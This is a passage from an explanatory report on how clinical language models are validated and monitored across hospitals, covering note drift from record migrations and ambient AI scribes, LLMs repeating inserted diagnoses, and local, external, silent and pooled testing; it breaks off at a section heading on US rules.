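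Whether the losses matter depends on the task. Liu and colleagues trained and tested prediction models on the original notes and then on the rephrased ones. Predictions of death in hospital, readmission and broad billing group were about as accurate with either. Assigning detailed diagnosis codes requires a model to pick up many small facts, and rephrasing whole notes lowered the F1 score on this task by 4 to 10%. Rephrasing the notes in chunks avoided much of that loss. When a model rephrased its own output over five rounds, diagnosis coding got gradually worse.

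These models were small, and their instructions called for a varied paraphrase in high-quality English, with no requirement to keep every fact. Larger models with stricter instructions would probably omit fewer facts. A hospital could measure this by running the same check on a few dozen of its own notes.

Rephrased notes can also be used for training. This leaves patients' records unchanged, so a detail invented in the rephrasing can't end up in anyone's chart. Liu and colleagues trained the diagnosis coder on the original and rephrased notes together, so that each case appeared in more than one wording, then tested it on notes that clinicians had written. The F1 score rose from 0.564 to 0.570 across all codes, and from 0.036 to 0.104 for codes that appeared only ten times in the data. All the notes came from the same hospital, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether this training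 would help with another hospital's language.

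## Changes over time at one hospital: new record systems and AI-written notes

A model can become less accurate at the hospital where it was tested, even if nobody changes the model, because the notes change. Some changes are gradual, such as outpatient notes getting longer over a decade. But a new record system, or software that drafts notes for clinicians, can change the text within weeks.

### A new record system at Mayo Clinic

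When a hospital replaces its EHR, staff start working with different templates, headings and shortcuts. *Contextual Variation of Clinical Notes induced by EHR Migration* (Miller, Moon and colleagues, 2023) compared the notes of two sets of physicians, covering four specialties, across EHR migrations at two Mayo Clinic sites. The notes differed significantly in syntax and meaning between record systems and between specialties, but only slightly between sites.

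So the software seems to have affected the notes more than the location did. But both sites belong to the same organisation, and unrelated hospitals may differ more. Notes from before and after a migration also come from different periods, so other changes in practice could explain part of the difference.

The Mayo study's abstract reports how much the notes varied and concludes that models need to account for differences between specialties if they are to generalise. It does not give any model's accuracy before and after the change, though Mikkelsen cites the study as evidence that migration had significant effects on the portability of language-processing models. The missing accuracy figures matter because the asthma study showed that two hospitals' notes can differ in wording but match in concepts. The Mayo result is good evidence that a new record system changes the text, but not that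 models become less accurate.

The months around a migration are also a poor time to study clinical notes or test a model. *Lexical associations can characterize clinical documentation trends related to palliative care* studied notes at the University of California, San Francisco, but left out 2012, when the hospital was introducing the Epic record system, because missing data and the phased introduction made that year's records hard to interpret. *Examining Electronic Medical Record Migration in a Team-Based Primary Care Clinic*, a case study from Ontario, found that migration changes the entire workflow as well as the software. Results from testing a model during the transition may therefore reflect a way of working that staff soon abandon.

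### Colonoscopy dates that would not have moved

A migration can also remove information without changing the notes. Mohapatra, Porth and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an end-to-end AI-driven colonoscopy recall workflow at scale*, describe how this could have happened at Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, which was replacing its own record system with Epic. The new system had a field for each patient's recall interval, the time until the next colonoscopy. In the old system, doctors had often written the interval only in a letter or a scanned report. Under the original migration plan, over 70% of the intervals would have been placeholders longer than the patient needed.

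A clinician or program relying on the new field would have had no sign of a problem. The team therefore used other software to convert the old scanned documents of 118,181 patients to text, then used GPT-4 Turbo to extract the intervals. The job took about nine hours and cost roughly $12,000 in computing.

On 326 notes that the team had not used to write the instructions, GPT-4 Turbo had an F1 of 0.89 (confidence interval 0.65 to 0.92), compared with 0.78 (0.58 to 0.82) for a rule-based program. These confidence intervals are wide and overlap, but a comparison on 21,172 patients gives clearer evidence that GPT-4 Turbo was more accurate. The two methods agreed for 96.1% of patients. Where they differed by more than six months, GPT-4 Turbo was right and the rule-based program wrong in 95.6% of cases. The rule-based program made errors with ranges, with intervals belonging to other appointments,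 and with recommendations such as "repeat at age 50".

GPT-4 Turbo made some similar mistakes. One letter listed a liver ultrasound every six months and a clinic visit in three months but gave no date for a colonoscopy, and the model reported three months as the colonoscopy interval. The team searched the full output for implausible values and attached a comment to each uploaded interval, naming its source and asking clinicians to confirm it. The paper's projection of up to 6,092 fewer bowel cancers comes from modelling based on assumptions taken from other sources, not from following patients.

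Other hospitals may lose different information. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another*, a systematic review, cites a report in which no two sites had migrated their data in the same way.

### How ambient scribes change notes

Ambient scribes are now common enough to change a hospital's notes as a whole. HealthDay's *AI Scribe Use Modestly Reduces Clinical Documentation Time* (2026) reports that 21% of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions had adopted one, so a model's input there would include both scribe-drafted and ordinary notes. The change can also be sudden. *Enterprise-wide simultaneous deployment of ambient scribe technology* (Wright, Nall and colleagues, 2026) describes a launch across an entire academic health system at once.

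The effect of AI scribes on note length varies. *Evaluation of an Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation Platform for Clinicians* followed 92 clinicians and found that the average progress note grew by about 5%, from 5,683 characters in the three months before the scribe to 5,961 in the three months after. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* found that notes written with a scribe were 690 characters shorter (95% confidence interval 273 to 1,107) after adjustment for the clinician, the patient's age and how ill the patient was. The unadjusted difference was 1,645 characters.

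Clinicians also edit the drafts, shortening some and lengthening others. In *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden (2025)*, which describes a scribe built by the telehealth company Included Health for its own use, drafts of the history section were on average 4% longer than the versions clinicians filed. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, the median draft had 168 words and the median final note had 203. Clinicians typically added 50 words and deleted none. Emergency doctors may need to add examination findings and test results that nobody said aloud, though the study's word counts can't confirm this.

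There is less evidence about vocabulary and structure. A scribe works from a conversation, so its draft can contain the patient's everyday words where a doctor would have used a clinical term. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation (2026)* set out to count such terms in 71,173 pairs of draft and final note sections, because earlier observations of clinicians' edits were largely qualitative. A model that reads the record uses the final version, so a hospital that samples only the scribe's drafts would not be monitoring the text the model uses.

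Reviewers in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes, each pair covering the same appointment. On a five-point scale, they rated the AI-written notes higher for organisation (4.67 against 3.89) and thoroughness (4.56 against 3.94), but slightly lower for accuracy (4.67 against 4.83). With 18 pairs, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

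Better organisation might help another model read the notes. None of these studies tested that.

### What happens when one LLM reads another's notes

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested how AI-written text affects an LLM that reads it later. (Liu and Nguyen also worked on the earlier study of rephrased MIMIC notes.) They gave seven "reader" models the records of 300 admissions from MIMIC-III, which predates LLMs. Each reader wrote the part of the discharge summary that describes the hospital stay, and the researchers compared this with the clinician's version.

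In one experiment, they made the records longer by inserting extra notes, which made up between 5% and 50% of the final text. They tried five kinds:

- summaries of the patient's earlier notes, written by the LLM Qwen3.8-27B
- assessments, plans and problem lists copied from earlier notes
- random passages copied from earlier notes
- template text with no facts about the patient
- the copied problem lists, reworded by Qwen3.8-27B but with the same content

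The inserted notes went into the same places each time. The first four kinds also had matching lengths, so neither length nor position could explain a difference between them.

The other experiment concerned over-diagnosis. Qwen3.8-27B reworded a passage in the record and added a diagnosis the record did not contain, describing it as a possibility not yet ruled out. The control was the same reworded passage without the added diagnosis. Some added diagnoses often occur alongside the patient's main illness ("related") and others rarely do ("unrelated").

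The table gives the main results with 95% confidence intervals. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, here on a scale from 0 to 100. The second column shows how much lower ROUGE-L was with AI summaries than with copied problem lists when either made up 25% of the record. The last two columns show how often the added diagnosis appeared in the reader's output but not in the control's.

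| Reader | Change in ROUGE-L | Related diagnosis repeated | Unrelated diagnosis repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B (main reader) | −0.66 (−0.86 to −0.45) | 24.6% (18.4 to 31.3) | 16.1% (11.7 to 21.0) |
| Gemma 4 12B | −0.76 (−0.96 to −0.58) | 10.2% (6.2 to 15.3) | 6.0% (3.2 to 9.2) |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.68 (−0.85 to −0.50) | 31.2% (24.4 to 38.1) | 23.9% (18.6 to 29.1) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | −0.98 (−1.28 to −0.66) | 5.8% (2.9 to 9.4) | 2.5% (0.8 to 4.5) |
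| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.75 (−1.00 to −0.49) | 9.7% (5.7 to 14.2) | 7.3% (4.5 to 10.5) |
| Llama 4 Scout | −1.13 (−1.48 to −0.79) | 6.2% (2.8 to 10.2) | 6.5% (3.6 to 10.1) |
| Qwen3.8 27B | −0.66 (−0.85 to −0.47) | not scored | not scored |

AI summaries lowered the score for every reader, including Qwen3.8-27B reading its own notes. The effect was small, about half as large as the ordinary variation between two runs of the same model, but it grew with the amount of AI text. Copied passages and template text mostly left the output as good as with the original record. When AI summaries made up half the record, an LLM judge rated the main reader's accuracy 0.47 points lower on a five-point scale than with random copied passages (0.34 to 0.59), and 0.43 points lower than with template text (0.31 to 0.55). When they made up 10% of the record, rated accuracy did not fall.

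The loss came from what the summaries contained, not from the AI's wording. Rewording the copied problem lists changed the main reader's ROUGE-L by −0.07, −0.07 and 0.00 points at 10%, 25% and 50% of the record, and all three intervals included zero.

It is less clear whether the readers' output became worse for a clinician. When AI summaries made up a quarter of the record, the main reader wrote longer summaries, with about four more claims each. The share of claims supported by the clinician's version fell by 3.7 percentage points, but the share that contradicted it barely changed. The evaluator checked the claims only against the clinician's version, not the whole record, so some unsupported claims may be true details the clinician left out. Part of the measured loss may come from the summaries' extra length.

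The over-diagnosis result is more worrying, although the readers followed their instructions to keep any hedge in the notes. A repeated diagnosis nearly always stayed "possible", and it became a confirmed diagnosis in at most 0.6% of pairs. The two readers rated most accurate repeated the most diagnoses, probably because a thorough summary includes more of what is in the record, true or not. Related diagnoses seemed to spread more than unrelated ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

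Overall quality scores did not show the problem. In 70 comparisons of summaries with and without the added diagnosis, only two score differences had intervals that excluded zero, and both were tiny. A hospital that tracked only average quality would have missed a false possibility in up to three in ten summaries.

A clinician on the team reviewed 24 pairs of summaries and judged only 14 of the added diagnoses to be over-diagnoses. Most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 appeared in the reader's summary, and the clinician thought five of those would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. These counts are not estimates of how often over-diagnosis happens, because the team chose half the pairs from cases where the evaluator had found a repeated diagnosis.

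The experiment also can't show how often real scribes add unsupported diagnoses. About 95% of the insertions used the exact title of a billing code, which is not how clinicians usually write. The length of the insertion also seemed to matter. When Nemotron wrote shorter insertions, the main reader repeated 10.2% of the related diagnoses and 8.3% of the unrelated ones. Liu and colleagues didn't test any frontier models, and they tested only one round of AI writing. In a real record, a repeated diagnosis could enter the discharge summary and then the notes for the next admission.

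### A study that found stable models

Changes in a hospital's records don't always make a model worse. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models (2024)* studied models that predict delirium, sepsis and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals. The researchers trained a separate model for each condition at each hospital on data from earlier years, then tested it on data from later years (2018 to 2021 at a community hospital, and 2019 to 2021 at a heart and diabetes centre). No model's AUROC differed significantly between years. At the community hospital, for example, the AUROC for sepsis was 0.963 in 2018 and 0.956 in 2021.

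Calibration was less stable, with predicted risks moving away from observed ones for delirium and sepsis at the community hospital, and slightly for sepsis at the heart centre. At the community hospital, the sepsis alert rate rose from 11.9% of cases in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while the share of patients with sepsis stayed at 1.7%. Even if the model had caught every case, only about 14% of its alerts would have been right in 2018 and about 10% in 2021. The researchers link the extra false alarms to records that contained more observations each year. They found no significant loss in the models' overall usefulness for decisions, and alert rates at the heart centre held steady.

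The study provides little evidence about language, even though its inputs included admission letters and nursing notes. A small language model first found disorders and clinical findings in the text, and a second program turned them into standard diagnosis codes. The risk models received these codes along with laboratory results, vital signs and drugs, but not the text. If staff had started using a term that the first model didn't recognise, a laboratory result could have made up for the missing code. The text step could therefore have become less accurate without affecting the final AUROC, and the paper doesn't report that step's accuracy by year.

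The test was also fairly easy, because the models made their predictions at the end of the stay, with all the patient's data available. Several of the researchers work for Dedalus HealthCare, a health software company. The results are still reasonable evidence that a model with many kinds of input can keep ranking patients well for several years, but not that a model using notes alone could.

### Watching the text for changes

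Labelling notes takes clinicians' time, so a hospital can't check a model's accuracy every day. But it can monitor the text automatically by comparing each month's notes with a reference set, such as the notes it last used to test the model.

The simplest measure is the rate of unseen terms, which is the share of words in the new notes that don't appear in the reference set. Names and typing errors keep this rate above zero in any month, so the useful signal is a rise above its usual level. A new drug or template would raise it, but it wouldn't detect a change in how often staff use words already in the reference set.

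Another measure is a language model's perplexity, which reflects how poorly the model predicts each token on average. It rises when familiar words appear in unfamiliar orders. AI-written notes may lower it, because text from one language model tends to be predictable to another, so a fall is worth investigating as well as a rise. The spread of note lengths may also help identify AI-written notes. In the collections that Mikkelsen compared, the standard deviation of note length was about 26 tokens for notes written by a small LLM and 143 for transcribed notes.

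Jensen-Shannon divergence compares how often each term occurs in two periods. Let P be the shares in the old notes, Q the shares in the new ones and M the average of the two. Then

JSD(P, Q) = H(M) − ½[H(P) + H(Q)]

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures in bits how evenly the uses are spread over the terms. The result runs from 0 (identical shares) to 1 (no terms in common).

Suppose clinicians used to write "chest pain" in 90% of mentions and "CP" in 10%, but after a template change they write "chest pain" in 40% and "CP" in 60%.

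| | "chest pain" | "CP" | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old notes (P) | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.469 |
| New notes (Q) | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.971 |
| Average (M) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.934 |

The divergence is 0.934 − ½(0.469 + 0.971), or about 0.21 bits. The rate of unseen terms would not have changed, because "CP" already appeared in the old notes.

This figure covers two terms. If they make up 1% of all the words in the notes and nothing else changes, the divergence for the whole vocabulary is 0.002 bits, which ordinary variation between months would probably hide. A hospital should therefore calculate the divergence separately for the terms its model depends on. It should also compare notes of the same type from the same department. Otherwise a busy winter in the emergency department could set off an alarm even if nobody has changed how they write.

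Whether a difference in writing style is detected also depends on the measure used. In *Comparative Analysis of Japanese Clinical Note Styles*, physicians and LLMs wrote up identical psychiatric cases. A measure based on the edits needed to turn one note into another separated the LLMs' notes from the physicians', but measures of shared word sequences did not do so clearly. Word sequences may still be useful for detecting other kinds of change. *Significant and Distinctive n-Grams in Oncology Notes* (Rahimian, Warner and colleagues, 2019) developed a method based on them to examine whether doctors wrote differently once patients could read their notes.

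### Why an alarm does not measure accuracy

A divergence of 0.21 bits doesn't show whether the model still works. Suppose the split between "chest pain" and "CP" shifts from 90/10 to 40/60. A model that recognises both terms equally well keeps the same recall, but the recall of a model that catches 95% of mentions of "chest pain" and 50% of mentions of "CP" falls from 0.91 to 0.68. The reverse shift gives the same divergence but would improve the second model's recall.

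A harmful change can also leave the divergence at zero. Suppose a hospital where "CP" means chest pain opens a clinic for children with cerebral palsy, which its staff also shorten to "CP", while the cardiologists start writing "chest pain" in full more often. The two terms could occur exactly as often as before, but many uses of "CP" would now mean cerebral palsy. A model that still treats every "CP" as chest pain would report symptoms the children don't have. Word counts can't detect this concept shift, but comparing the words around "CP" in the old and new notes might, if the two meanings appear in different contexts.

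The over-diagnosis experiment is a harder case because one added phrase in a long record would barely change any of these measures and would look like ordinary clinical language.

An alarm is a reason to label some recent notes and test the model on them, but the regular local tests are still needed in months without an alarm.

### When the vendor changes the model

Text monitoring also can't detect when a vendor replaces the LLM behind a product, which can change accuracy overnight while the notes stay the same.

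The colonoscopy project shows this on a small scale. GPT-4 read a recommendation to return at age 45 as an interval of 45 years. After Mohapatra and colleagues switched to GPT-4 Turbo and refined the instructions, the error disappeared on the same 20 difficult cases. Because they changed both, the improvement may not be due to the model alone. They also ran the new version on the notes they had already labelled, to check that it had not introduced errors elsewhere. They could do this because they worked with named, dated versions of both models. A hospital can run the same check before it accepts an update, provided the vendor announces the update and lets the hospital keep the old version until the test is finished.

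An update to the model inside an ambient scribe changes the tool clinicians use and can also change the text of their notes. A separate program that reads the finished notes may then become less accurate, even though its own vendor has changed nothing. To trace such a loss, a hospital needs a dated record of every update to both the software that writes its notes and the software that reads them.

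## Validating safety across hospitals and care settings

US hospitals send data on heart patients to national registries, which use it to measure the quality of care. Trained staff called abstractors read each patient's record and answer hundreds of set questions. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) tested how well LLMs could answer these questions from unprocessed records. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the harder questions and Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and smaller model, for the easier ones.

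At the first of two academic centres, the LLM searched three patients' records for every source that might help answer each question. Questions about medical history and risk factors had an average of 89 candidate sources, and the model could answer from only 42% of them. Abstractors used these results to choose which documents to give the model for each group of questions. At the second centre, the model answered questions about 25 patients using only those types of documents.

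Overall accuracy at the second centre was 89.6%, counting partial matches as correct. Two abstractors independently produced the reference answers, agreed on about 98% of the questions and settled the rest by discussion. The table covers the 157 questions that had at least 20 answers.

| Type of question | Number of questions | Mean accuracy | Lowest and highest question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication or event (was a drug given, did a complication occur) | 62 | 96.1% | 78.3% to 100% |
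| Presence of a condition | 41 | 94.9% | 68% to 100% |
| Administrative details | 18 | 93.7% | 48% to 100% |
| Laboratory values and measurements | 10 | 90.1% | 72% to 100% |
| Clinical interpretation | 22 | 76.6% | 12% to 100% |
| Timing of events | 4 | 62.0% | 20% to 88% |

The model correctly gave the reason for the patient's visit to the catheterisation laboratory for 3 of 25 patients (12%), and the time of arrival for 20%. It had instructions to decline when it was unsure, but it declined only 1% of all questions and 4.9% of those about timing.

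Easy questions tended to apply to more patients, so they carried more weight in the average accuracy of 89.6%. When Matheson and colleagues weighted each of the 232 questions equally, accuracy was 84.0%. A hospital that saw only these averages would not know that the model usually got the arrival time wrong.

The study does not isolate the effect of language. The model scored 68% on whether the patient had a history of myocardial infarction, partly because some patients report a heart attack that nobody confirmed. A model could expand "PMH MI" correctly and still give the wrong answer under the registry's definition. Arrival times can differ between the ambulance handover, the triage note and the nursing intake, which would be a problem even if every note were in plain English. The two centres also used different registries, so their results cannot show whether the model worked better at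 one than at the other.

Matheson and colleagues argue that the hardest questions have findable answers, because the abstractors agreed on 98% of answers overall. But the researchers did not record agreement for each type of question. The abstractors disagreed on about 84 of the 4,214 answers, and the four timing questions produced only about 100 answers, so they could have disagreed on most of the timing answers and still reached 98%. The researchers acknowledge that the many easy questions raise this figure.

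Two of the four authors work for Carta Healthcare, the company that ran the study, and the other two advise it. Carta's own abstractors supplied the reference answers. The result reflects well on the abstractors but not on the LLM, so an independent check would be useful. The sample of patients was also small. For example, the model answered the question on myocardial infarction correctly for 17 of 25 patients, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 83%.

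### How a small test can miss a problem with shorthand

A local test can hide a language problem if it reports only an average. Suppose a supplier promises that its model finds 95% of patients with a certain condition. At one hospital, the model finds 95% of the cases in ordinary notes but only 60% of those in notes with local shorthand, which contain a fifth of all cases. Its overall sensitivity at that hospital is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.60, or 88%.

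The hospital doesn't know this, so it tests the model on notes with a known number of true cases. If the model finds a share p of n cases, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

| Notes tested | True cases | Share found | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notes, small test | 50 | 88% | 79% to 97% |
| All notes, larger test | 100 | 88% | 82% to 94% |
| Shorthand notes within the small test | 10 | 60% | 30% to 90% |

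With 50 cases, the interval includes the 95% that the supplier promised, so the hospital can't say the promise is false. With 100 cases, the hospital can say so, because the interval narrowly excludes 95%. The formula is rough for small samples, and when the product finds 44 cases out of 50, the conclusion depends on the method. An exact calculation gives an upper limit of 95.5%, while the Wilson interval, another common method, gives 94%. A hospital shouldn't accept or reject a product because of that difference. With 100 cases, all three methods exclude 95%.

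These figures also assume that the sensitivity measured in the test equals the true sensitivity. If the hospital repeated the small test many times with new notes, the model would find at least 46 of the 50 cases (92%) in about a quarter of the tests. After a result that high, the hospital would probably stop investigating.

The problem lies in the 10 shorthand cases, where the result is 60%, plus or minus 30 points. That is low enough to justify labelling more shorthand notes, but too uncertain to show how bad the problem is. A report that gave only the total would not show the problem.

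### What to sample and report separately

A random sample of notes is wasteful here because most of the labelling goes into ordinary notes, where the model works. Suppose the hospital can label 100 true cases. A random 100 would include about 20 from shorthand notes, which gives an interval of plus or minus 21 points for that group. Taking 50 cases from each group instead narrows that interval to plus or minus 14 points.

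To estimate overall sensitivity from such a sample, the hospital has to weight each group by its real share of cases (80% and 20% here), not by its half of the sample. The overall estimate is then slightly more precise than the one from the random 100, at plus or minus 5.5 points compared with 6.4.

A text search can find notes that use shorthand, but only shorthand that someone has listed, so the hospital also needs a random sample of the remaining notes to find unlisted terms. It should not use the model to identify the true cases, because the test would then leave out every case the model missed. Laboratory results or billing codes can help find cases independently of the model, although codes miss some.

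The results in earlier sections suggest which groups to keep apart:

- notes with and without local abbreviations, especially abbreviations that have a different meaning elsewhere
- each department, care setting and type of document where staff will use the model, since the epilepsy models lost the most accuracy on notes by non-neurologists at their own institution
- notes from before and after the latest change of template or record system
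- notes drafted by an ambient scribe and notes that clinicians wrote themselves

For each group, the hospital should report missed cases and false alarms separately, along with the number of true cases. A sensitivity of 90% means little if the model found 9 out of only 10 cases. The hospital should also choose the groups before it sees any results, because with a dozen small groups, one or two will probably look bad by chance.

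Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the smaller outcome category. The rule is for models that predict risks, but the calculations above suggest a similar number for models that read notes. That is a lot for a small hospital, because if 5% of notes contain the condition, someone has to read about 2,000 randomly chosen notes to find 100 cases.

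### Reference answers also depend on local knowledge

A test with enough cases can still give misleading results if the people who wrote the reference answers misunderstood the notes. In the cardiology clinic from the earlier example, 90 of every 100 uses of "MS" mean mitral stenosis. Suppose an outside annotator labels all 100 as multiple sclerosis. A model that makes the same mistake scores 100%, although it is right only 10% of the time, and a model that reads every note correctly scores 10%.

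A second annotator from outside the department may not catch a misreading, because two outsiders can misread a note in the same way. Agreement between annotators is therefore necessary but not enough. For ambiguous shorthand, at least one annotator should work in the department that wrote the notes, or be able to ask someone who does. If nothing in the record settles the meaning, the reference answer should be "unclear", and the test should give the model credit for saying so.

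Experts also disagree when there is no shorthand to misread. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study in which seven radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. In another study, individual clinicians recorded between about 0 and 20% of their patients as using hormonal therapy. Those who recorded high rates had asked about it more thoroughly, and the clinicians defined hormonal therapy differently.

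Labelling is slow, so hospitals may want to use an LLM for it. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had ten physicians and nine LLMs judge whether answers to exam-style questions were correct. The physicians agreed with each other only moderately (average kappa 0.61). The best LLM, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the physicians' consensus about as well as an individual physician did (0.69 compared with 0.71).

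That is encouraging for questions about general medical knowledge. But four of the five LLMs that judged their own answers rated them more generously than models from other families did, and seven of the nine judges almost never declined to judge. An LLM labeller could misread a ward's private shorthand in the same way as the tested model and never flag the label as uncertain. A hospital could still use an LLM to label the plain notes if local staff check a sample and label the shorthand notes themselves.

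### Broad external validation

External validation means testing a model on patients other than those its developers used, usually from another hospital or a later period. A test at one hospital provides little evidence of how the model will perform at the next, but a test across many varied hospitals can provide much more. Van Calster and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that performs well on recent data from tens of locations in very different settings, with little variation between locations. They call this "important and reassuring", although it would not guarantee good results in a new location.

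A broad test also shows how much a model's accuracy varies. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting death in hospital from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The average AUROC was 0.77, but a new hospital could expect its own to fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87. The number of deaths there could be anywhere from about a quarter of the number predicted to almost twice as many, so a buyer would know not to rely on the average.

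External tests can also expose a model that relies on a local shortcut. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture images matched on patient characteristics and hospital details such as the scanner, the AUROC fell to 0.52, close to chance. A model that reads notes could likewise learn to treat a template used on the sickest ward as a sign of high risk. Testing only at that hospital would make the shortcut look like skill, and the hospital would discover the problem only when the ward changed its template.

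*From bedside to bench* describes external validation as essential for any tool that people will use outside the place where it was developed. External validation also saves effort, because one good study can rule out a poor model for every hospital considering buying it.

### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, argue that testing a model elsewhere cannot establish that it is safe or useful at a particular hospital. They propose that each hospital test a model before using it and periodically afterward. Researchers often choose external datasets for their availability rather than their similarity to the hospitals that will use the model. Staff at different hospitals may also act differently on the same output, so a model that stays accurate may still help patients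 at one hospital but not at another.

Their most striking example is a model for predicting readmission, whose inputs depend on how a hospital works. If it did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, they write, one would have to ask why, since the patients, care and data differ so much. They also cite Epic, the record software company, which announced that it would tune its widely used sepsis model to each hospital's patients after criticism of the model's performance at individual hospitals.

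This argument applies less directly to a model that extracts facts. A note either records a penicillin allergy or it doesn't, whether it was written in Durham or Mumbai, so a good extraction model should in principle work in both. But hospitals may use different notation for allergies and may record them in different parts of the chart. A test on other hospitals' notes can miss these differences, as the gaps between hospitals in earlier sections show. There is therefore a strong case for testing extraction models locally too, though for a different reason.

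Good evidence from prediction models supports repeating the tests. EuroSCORE estimates the risk of death after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues report that between 2001 and 2011, actual mortality in Great Britain and Ireland fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, while the model's average estimate rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Its AUROC did not steadily worsen, so a hospital that tracked only that measure would not have noticed the growing overestimate.

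The proposal to *replace* external validation is harder to accept. A local test cannot compare a product's performance at one hospital with its performance elsewhere, and at a small hospital it may be too imprecise to rule out even a poor model. Youssef and colleagues make their case in a two-page paper, without an experiment comparing the two approaches. Van Calster and colleagues also recommend a local study before a hospital starts to use a model, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether other tests are still worth doing. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* describes growing calls for testing at each site but treats external validation as the step before it.

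*Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* suggests matching the test to the planned use. A model built for one institution needs testing on that institution's earlier and later patients, while one meant for many institutions needs testing at several. The same seems right for notes: a hospital that writes rules for its own reports needs little evidence from elsewhere, but a company that sells a model to 200 hospitals needs evidence from multiple sites.

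### Central testing for hospitals without the staff

Many hospitals have nobody who can design such a test, and some have too few patients to run one. If a hospital has 3,000 admissions a year and a condition affects 2% of them, it would see about 60 cases annually. By the time it had 100 cases, it might have a new note template or a new version of the model.

A central body could test each product once on notes from many hospitals, and again whenever the supplier changed it. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, a systematic review, found recommendations for outside validators such as governing bodies or independent expert committees. A central tester could keep its notes secret so that developers could not train on them, and compare products on the same notes. It could also pay for careful labelling that small hospitals could not afford on their own.

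A central test set is limited because it contains the shorthand of the hospitals that supplied it. Badano, a scientist at the FDA, the US agency that regulates medical devices, said at an FDA advisory meeting that standard test sets allow large-scale comparisons but risk rewarding models that fit one particular dataset. Central annotators may also misread unfamiliar notes.

For models that read notes, it makes sense to use external or central results first to reject weak products. A smaller local test can then focus on what is unusual about the hospital's own notes, because the earlier results will already have shown that the model can recognise diabetes in plain English. A hospital that can't run even this smaller test should limit the model to uses where staff check every output against the original note.

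### Silent trials

The usual objection to local testing is the amount of work it takes. In the registry study, abstractors produced 9,430 answers to build a reference set for 28 patients. Few hospitals could do that every year for every product.

A silent trial avoids part of the cost of validation. The hospital runs the model on live notes but hides its output from the staff treating the patients, then compares the output with what turns out to be true. Youssef and colleagues suggest starting with old records, then running the model silently, then fine-tuning it on data from the silent period. They write that even a small amount of local data can be valuable for adapting a model. The hospital must keep some of the labelled notes out of the fine-tuning so that it can test the model fairly.

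A silent trial can reveal faults that a test on prepared files would miss. The software that feeds the model may leave out a type of note, cut off long documents, or send a nurse's entry an hour late. The model's mistakes do not put patients at risk during the trial because nobody acts on its output. Clinicians' diagnoses are also a cleaner reference because the clinicians have not seen that output.

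Reference answers take almost no work to obtain when the record already stores the outcome. When a fact appears only in the notes, someone has to read them, and checking for false alarms takes much less reading than checking for missed cases. Suppose a model flags 60 of 1,000 notes and reviewers confirm 44. The hospital has to read only those 60 notes to calculate the model's precision, 73%.

Recall depends on how many cases the model missed among the 940 notes it did not flag. If reviewers read 100 of these at random and find one missed case, the best estimate is about nine missed cases in total and a recall of 82%. But one case in 100 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5.4%, which would be 51 missed cases, so recall could be anywhere from 46% to nearly 100%.

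Unfamiliar shorthand tends to lower a model's recall first, so a hospital that reviews only the model's alerts could run a silent trial for months without noticing the drop. Reviewers can catch more missed cases by searching the unflagged notes for local terms connected with the condition and reading the matching notes first. They would still have to read some of the remaining notes, because the search will not find terms missing from their list.

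A silent trial also cannot show how staff will respond to the output, since clinicians may ignore a good suggestion or accept a bad one. Once the model is in use, its effects become part of the data. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if a model leads staff to prevent some of the deaths it predicts, those predictions will look wrong. A six-week trial in spring also won't cover winter patients or the new doctors who arrive in August and write notes in their own way.

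### Pooled test sets

Hospitals can also share the work by contributing labelled notes to a common test set. If 20 hospitals each supply 50 true cases, the test set will have 1,000, enough to measure an average sensitivity of around 90% to within about two percentage points.

The average can still hide a failure at one hospital. If a model finds 95% of cases at 19 of 20 hospitals and 60% at the last, its pooled sensitivity is about 93%. The pooled study helps the last hospital only if the report gives each hospital's result separately. With 50 cases at that hospital, the 60% estimate has a confidence interval of plus or minus 14 points, which is wide but clearly below 95%.

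Each hospital's own staff should label the notes it contributes, but all hospitals need to use the same label definitions. Otherwise, differences in measured accuracy between hospitals will partly reflect how they applied the labels. Where notes cannot leave the hospital, each site can run the same test program on its own notes and send back only the counts of right and wrong answers.

A hospital that contributed no notes to the shared test set can learn how much a model's accuracy varies between sites, but not where it would fall in that range. It can get a rough idea by comparing its own abbreviations, headings and note types with those in the set. The organisers would have to replace some of the notes every year, because the set becomes outdated and developers who repeatedly see their results on it will gradually tune their models to it, even if they never see the notes.

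### US rules

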